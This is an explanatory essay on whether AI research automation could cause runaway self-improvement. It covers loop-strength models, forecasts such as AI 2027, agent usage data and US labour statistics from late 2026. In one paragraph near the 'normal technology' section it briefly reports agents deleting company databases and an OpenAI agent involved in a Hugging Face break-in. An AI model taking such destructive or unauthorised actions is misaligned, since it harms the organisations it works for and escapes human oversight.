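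Other calculations give results closer to the threshold for runaway growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI as taking over a growing share of research tasks while getting cheaper at the tasks it already does. Both kinds of progress must be fast enough for growth to run away, and neither can make up for the other. With computing power and human labour held fixed, growth ran away in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

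An earlier report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would make an explosion likely. But it measured effort by the number of human researchers. Computing power for experiments was also growing quickly, so some of the progress it credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power.

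The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look instead at spending, and find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude from their growth model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because even in the runaway example above, research gets 1.74 times as expensive with each doubling. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because it rises when chips become scarce. Todd notes that the price of renting chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

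Research costs can rise while the price of using AI falls rapidly, because reaching a new level of performance gets more expensive even as repeating an old one gets cheaper. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year. This fall still strengthens the self-improvement loop, because the same budget buys much more AI labour each year.

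A company could use that cheap labour to run millions of agents at once. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this would help less than many models assume. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solve many problems faster but add little on the hardest ones. In the growth model, this means a low λ. If λ were 0.5, growth would slow even at β = 0.8. Naam acknowledges that such experiments are few and necessarily use today's agents.

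The main weakness of the sceptical estimates is that they average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful, while a runaway depends on how strong the loop is now. The gain reported by Anthropic's staff doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If their reports were accurate and the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart, the latest step would have passed the 15% threshold. The reports are probably exaggerated, but Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is rising. Naam also relies partly on how rarely OpenAI's agents finish research tasks without help, but the loop can strengthen while people are still part of it.

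*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so observers cannot simply wait for an obvious speed-up. It also shows that progress can be very fast in a system that has not crossed the threshold. In the basic formula, a tool that produces a one-time doubling of researchers' productivity doubles the growth rate but leaves λ and β unchanged. The twofold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic could be a one-off gain of this kind.

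### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks such calculations miss how suddenly AI can master a field. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that this was possible because a computer can score the results, and that the same is true of AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), his main example of such a score is the pretraining loss on text the model has not seen. Other examples are how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

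Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He argues that progress in AI research would spread to other fields because better learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for other text and for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

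The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much time and computing it takes to check a result. A proof checker can reject a bad proof within minutes on an ordinary computer. Testing a new training method means training a model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so small experiments are an unreliable guide to what works at large scale. METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which also counts against Patel's argument.

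One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel replied that the basic measures already exist, and that ordinary machine-learning researchers can produce the data to improve on them. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and artificially generated text. An AI researcher could automate that work. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that artificial data works best where a program can discard wrong answers, as in mathematics and code. Patel and Han's result may not extend to fields where only an expert can recognise a good answer.

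Patel's argument also depends on gains in research carrying over to everything else. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*. People who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well, but Hanson suspects that this reflects better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks that a machine could learn from mathematics and apply everywhere. The model by Cunningham and colleagues also allows the abilities that improve algorithms to accelerate while the broader abilities that matter to the economy do not.

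Benchmarks give Hanson some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures became two to three times as fast when reasoning models arrived, but all three consist largely of mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But WeirdML is also a coding test, with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about work outside software.

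Evidence from Anthropic in December 2026 weakens one objection to Patel. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that recent growth in capabilities has come more from better algorithms than from larger training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of that number had usually been too high. A company can therefore make a great deal of progress without continually increasing the size of its training runs.

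But Kaplan's evidence covers the computing power used to train the finished models, not the computing power researchers needed to discover the better algorithms. He called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The algorithms also improved while companies were rapidly adding staff and chips, so we can't tell from their progress what would happen if only AI labour grew. If algorithms have improved faster than outsiders thought, the true loop strength may be closer to the right-hand column of the table, but research effort may also have grown faster than they thought.

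### AI 2027 and the latest forecasts

The best-known description of a runaway is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. Coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and AI passes the human level in the middle of that year. Superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

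The forecasters have since revised their dates twice. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that at the end of 2025 they thought events were moving more slowly than the scenario. Kokotajlo then expected the crucial step around 2030, and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. In November 2026 they moved the dates earlier. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes their new forecast that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

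Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. If METR is right, they say, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Other comparisons are less favourable. The scenario implied that by July 2026 the best AI would complete tasks of about 11 hours with 80% reliability. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam estimates about four hours for OpenAI's best model that month and about 11 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the July figure was roughly 15 minutes. In a later essay, Naam adds that this figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but progress seems to be close to the scenario for well-specified work and far behind it for AI research without human help.

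Other forecasts vary widely. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. In February 2026, a simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

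Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. On 25 November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. These are personal judgements by people who know the technology well but work for a company that sells it. They are also forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of runaway growth. Progress at its present pace could produce AGI even if the self-improvement loop remains too weak to sustain itself.

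## Usage data and economic statistics

How much AI changes society depends on what it can do, who uses it and what they use it for. Usage data give the earliest evidence. Economic statistics take months to appear, and they mix the effects of AI with those of interest rates, trade and many other factors.

### What people do with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model classified each session from its transcript. According to automatic logs, more than 90% of the sessions it labelled as writing or changing code had done so. The study leaves out runs in which no person takes part, which are a substantial share of use.

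| Main activity | All sessions | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building something new | 25% | | |
| Fixing broken code | 26% | 33% | 19% |
| Testing code and coordinating other agents | 5% | | |
| Deploying, configuring and running software | 17% | 14% | 21% |
| Understanding a system or planning a change | 14% | | |
| Analysing data and writing documents | 13% | about 10% | about 20% |

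For each session, the model also listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four prompts, each of which set off around ten actions. Most people therefore use the agent to carry out their plans, though some may be keeping control of decisions that Claude could make.

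The model inferred users' occupations from clues such as file names and legal or financial documents, and was instructed not to treat coding itself as evidence of a programming job. It could infer an occupation for only about 70% of sessions, so the exact share of non-programmers is uncertain. Software-related jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, the arts and media, management, and science.

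In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations did nearly as well as people in software jobs. 29% of their sessions reached "verified success", compared with 34% for the software group. This strict measure requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, as well as the model's judgement that the user got what they wanted. The rates of at least partial success in the two groups were 88% and 89%.

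Knowledge of the task mattered more than coding experience. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

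Part of this gap may come from the method. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. But if the pattern is real, Claude Code removes much of the need to know programming and much less of the need to understand the problem.

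### Agents on GitHub and in offices

*Agentic Much?* estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted coding agents. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), looked at projects started after August 2025. By early April 2026, 72% of these had traces of agents, compared with 26% of the older projects. Among projects with agent configuration files, 42% of the new ones and 20% of the older ones had agents help with more than a fifth of their code changes.

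The new projects are not typical of all software, because the sample includes only public projects with some popularity and at least 5,000 lines of code, and many of them are themselves tools for AI agents. But some developers leave no trace of the agents they use, so the true figures could be higher.

Agents were still uncommon outside programming at the start of 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public API in February.

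Claude Cowork gives office workers the abilities of Claude Code in an ordinary chat window. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions from May. Business operations, such as combining scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of sessions, and writing and slides another 16.4%. Software development was only 8.7%, partly because developers use Claude Code for that. Legal and compliance work was 1.3% and customer support 0.8%. People mostly delegate the paperwork around a job and do the central part themselves.

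OpenAI's figures show how much adoption varies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of the company's agent, Codex, with use of ChatGPT up to June 2026.

| Users of either product | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of the text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

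OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations after August 2025. Multiples this large can result from a very small starting number. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that software is still the core use.

The three groups use the models differently, so adoption depends on more than what the models can do. Johnston and colleagues attribute the differences to circumstances such as whether the agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect, and whether anyone can review the results. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use and colleagues who know the tools well.

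### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) build a general theory on this difference between capability and use. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that its large economic effects will take decades. In July 2026 Narayanan compared AI's eventual importance to that of the industrial revolution. By Karnofsky's definition such a technology would be transformative, so the dispute is about how quickly AI will have these effects and whether people can control it.

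The theory separates four stages. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates them with software:

- **Methods:** researchers improve the underlying models.
- **Products:** companies turn the models into something useful, such as a coding agent.
- **Early adoption:** people try the products and learn how to use them well.
- **Adaptation:** organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology. Companies might stop buying standard software, for example, and have agents write programs for each team.

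Progress in one stage doesn't guarantee progress in the next. Narayanan thinks adaptation has barely begun, even in software.

One reason adoption is slow is that agents are unreliable. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks, but if it has a 30% chance of failing on any task, somebody has to check all its work. Standard benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Adoption is also slow because companies have to connect agents to their existing systems, write down what their employees know, and follow rules that sometimes forbid the use of AI.

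Adaptation is slower still because people have to change how they work together. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI mainly speeds up the building, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If that third took no time, an engineer could still do only 1.5 times as much. This roughly fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

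A critic could reply that AI will take over the other parts too. In the Claude Code study, Claude already made about 30% of the planning decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, people move to more valuable ones. That has often happened before, but their answer makes the theory hard to refute, because any work people still do can count as the part AI cannot replace.

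They expect people to stay in charge while machines do most of the work, as with a crane and its operator. They argue that using law and shared norms to keep people accountable works better than trying to slow the technology. They regard stories of agents deleting company databases as shocking exceptions, but admit that nobody measures how often people leave agents poorly supervised in important work. OpenAI took days to identify its own agent after the Hugging Face break-in.

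By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had kept most of the theory. Narayanan still expects adaptation to take decades and denies that any lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *At a glance*, he and Kapoor list an August essay arguing from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

The emphasis has changed on two points. In 2025 they rejected scenarios of very rapid take-off. Narayanan now says the theory holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he thinks companies could achieve some form of self-improvement. He also accepts one version of the claim that AGI is here, namely that current models could transform the economy as people gradually remove the barriers to using them.

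In July he said that models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. Four months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community certified the proof. This weakens his argument, but it does less damage to his broader claim that AI is much better at verifiable tasks, because software could check the proof.

### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

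Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that hospitals and courts still use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious institutions. While hospitals deliberated over specialised software, doctors started using ChatGPT. In one study, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Unlike a steam engine, a system that understands ordinary language needs little installation or user training.

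This is a good answer about early adoption but a weaker one about adaptation, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still works in a hospital with the same staff, rules and waiting lists.

The deeper objection is that earlier technologies did not do research. A dynamo couldn't design a better dynamo, or the factory around it. AI companies face little regulation and adopt their own tools at once, as OpenAI did with Codex. If AI speeds up their research, capabilities could advance quickly while the rest of the economy is still adapting. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting systems to remove other obstacles, for instance by helping to persuade officials to reduce bureaucracy.

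How convincing this is depends partly on the strength of the self-improvement loop, which most estimates still put below the level at which it would sustain itself. It also depends on the obstacle. Agents already speed up part of their own adoption by writing the software that connects them to a company's systems, but they can do much less about a clinical trial, which Narayanan notes may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

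Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the disagreement as being about where progress happens. In AI 2027 it happens mostly inside a laboratory, while in Narayanan and Kapoor's theory each advance needs feedback from real use. Waymo's self-driving cars, in development for 20 years, support the second view. The AI Futures Project responds that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so learning from real experience need not be slow. This example shows that faster learning is possible, but not that AI research will soon achieve it.

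### Electricity and computers

Narayanan's main historical example is the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Narayanan says this took 40 years. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* counts from the invention of the motor and gives a figure of about 50 years.

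Productivity statistics were also slow to reflect earlier technologies. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, electric power did not show up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station. The economist Robert Solow said the same of computers in 1987. American productivity growth then rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% in the mid-1990s, stayed there for roughly a decade and fell back.

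| Technology | Starting point | First clear rise in US productivity growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's station, 1882 | Around 1920 | Nearly 40 years |
| Personal computers | IBM PC, 1981 | Mid-1990s | About 14 years |
| Language models | ChatGPT, 2022 | None clear by late 2026 | 4 years so far |

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, accept that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. They add that trying AI costs far less than buying a computer, and that most people made little use of AI. In August 2024 it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming AI made people 25% more productive during those hours, the estimated gain in national productivity was 0.125%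 to 0.875%.

AI should take effect sooner than electricity did, because it runs on computers and networks that companies already own. But two precedents are too few to predict how much sooner, and judging by either one, a large effect after four years would be surprising.

### The American economy in late 2026

The table gives the latest figures, from reports by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Axios, HRD America, Fortune and International Business Times in November and December 2026. The two figures from Fortune are Goldman Sachs estimates.

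| Measure | Latest figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in nonfarm businesses | Up 2.1% on the year, third quarter | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | Growing at 4.3% a year, third quarter | Axios |
| Unemployment | 4.0%, November | HRD America |
| Jobs on company payrolls | Down 6,000, November | HRD America |
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI | 208,000, May 2023 to October 2026 | Fortune |
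| Construction jobs tied to data centres | 319,000 above trend | Fortune |
| Pay and benefits as a share of national income | 49.6%, third quarter | International Business Times |

Growth in output per hour is only about equal to its average since 1947 and is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Output per hour is a more direct measure of whether machines are replacing people than the combination of rapid growth and stalled hiring, which might suggest that they are.

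Axios reports that spending on AI infrastructure was one reason the government revised GDP growth up. A data centre counts towards GDP as companies build it, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. Strong growth in 2026 is therefore good evidence that companies expect a lot from AI, but poor evidence that AI has made the rest of the economy more productive. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, also points out that short-run growth depends on many factors besides technology, including how much people want to buy.

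### Layoffs, hiring and young workers

Companies attribute an average of about 5,000 layoffs a month to AI. American employers normally lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month, so AI accounts for roughly 0.3% of the total even if every attribution is correct.

Many layoffs attributed to AI probably have other causes. Narayanan and Kapoor examined several well-known cases and found other causes in each. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. In a survey of executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% said they had made them because of AI already in use.

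New York State requires companies to declare on mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said that it did, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This figure could be too low because companies may prefer not to report AI's role, just as counts based on public announcements can be too high.

Most of the effect also won't show up in layoffs, because employers can save money more easily by not replacing people who leave. Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave about 9% fewer jobs than otherwise. The estimate can't include people who left to work for themselves.

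Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found the same pattern of few layoffs and less hiring in interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026) reports that employees had lost jobs to automation at only two of the companies. About two thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI, while ten had hired more.

Less hiring hurts beginners most. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company's managers now put more weight on judgement and independence than on technical skill. But Anthropic is an extreme case, and other companies may not change in the same way.

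The best-known national study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2025. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After allowing for shocks that hit whole companies, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

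Other researchers found little effect on work. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT's release. The jobs of recent graduates had diverged slightly from those of older graduates, but a slowing job market could also explain this. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

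These findings can all be true, because the payroll study looks at the group most likely to be harmed, while the other two mostly average over everyone. The fall began soon after 2022, when AI could replace very little programming and technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic, which weakens the case that AI caused it. All three studies use data from before the agents of late 2025. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but how much of the fall it caused is still uncertain.

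A drop in the number of beginners doesn't necessarily mean the profession is shrinking. DeLong notes in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development* that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000, but it also had 2.25 million software developers, whose jobs include much more than writing code.

### Very capable AI in a little-changed world

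Soon after Claude found the Jacobian counterexample, the economist Noah Smith described a puzzle on his blog, Noahpinion. He thinks people have built machines smarter than themselves, and that AGI "is certainly here". Yet most people live and work as before, and slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than ten years ago.

Smith considers two answers. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as poor governance. Chollet suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails, however clever the forecaster. Smith replies that AI could still raise productivity greatly because companies can run more copies of it by building more data centres, but can't manufacture more people.

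A simpler answer is that Smith's premise holds only in some fields. The systems that prove theorems also lost money in all 15 of Andon Labs' businesses, and most jobs are more like running a shop than proving a theorem.

The explanations lead to different expectations. If bottlenecks are the cause, AI's effects should keep growing for years even without better models. If intelligence has diminishing returns, better models will add little in fields that are hard to predict. If the models are too weak at messy work, the effects should rise sharply once models improve at it.

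Current statistics can't distinguish these cases, or distinguish an ordinary technology from the start of a much larger change. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in its first year and the addition doubled each year, the first five additions would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 points. Productivity growth often varies by a point for other reasons, so the first three years would look normal. In the third year, AI would look the same as a technology that adds a steady 0.4 points a year, but by the fifth its effect would be four times as large. Companies that are still reorganising may also lose productivity at first, because their staff spend time on changes that raise output later.

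A September 2026 paper by the economists Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues gives figures to watch for and describes three scenarios, which are not forecasts, for the United States in 2030. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) summarises the scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
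| Wages in office and professional jobs compared with no AI | | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income (60% at the start) | | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.5% among office and professional workers | 11.9% overall |

Spread over four years, the modest scenario adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which is easy to miss. The substantial scenario adds about 2 points a year, which should be obvious within two or three years. Wage patterns may be more informative than total growth, because a data-centre construction boom could raise GDP but would not explain office wages falling behind manual wages nationwide.

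The share of income that goes to workers is harder to interpret. It was 49.6% in the latest statistics, which would make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. But this figure can't be compared with the paper's 60%, which is based on a different measure, and high profits in a few companies could lower the share without widespread automation.

AI companies' sales give an earlier signal. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, sales of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth this fast can't continue for long unless customers outside the technology industry find AI valuable enough to keep paying for it.

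The most direct sign of a break from earlier technology would be agents finishing useful work with less human attention. Business Today reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer. Sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% of the total in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Human attention therefore limits how much agents get done, even at a company built around them.
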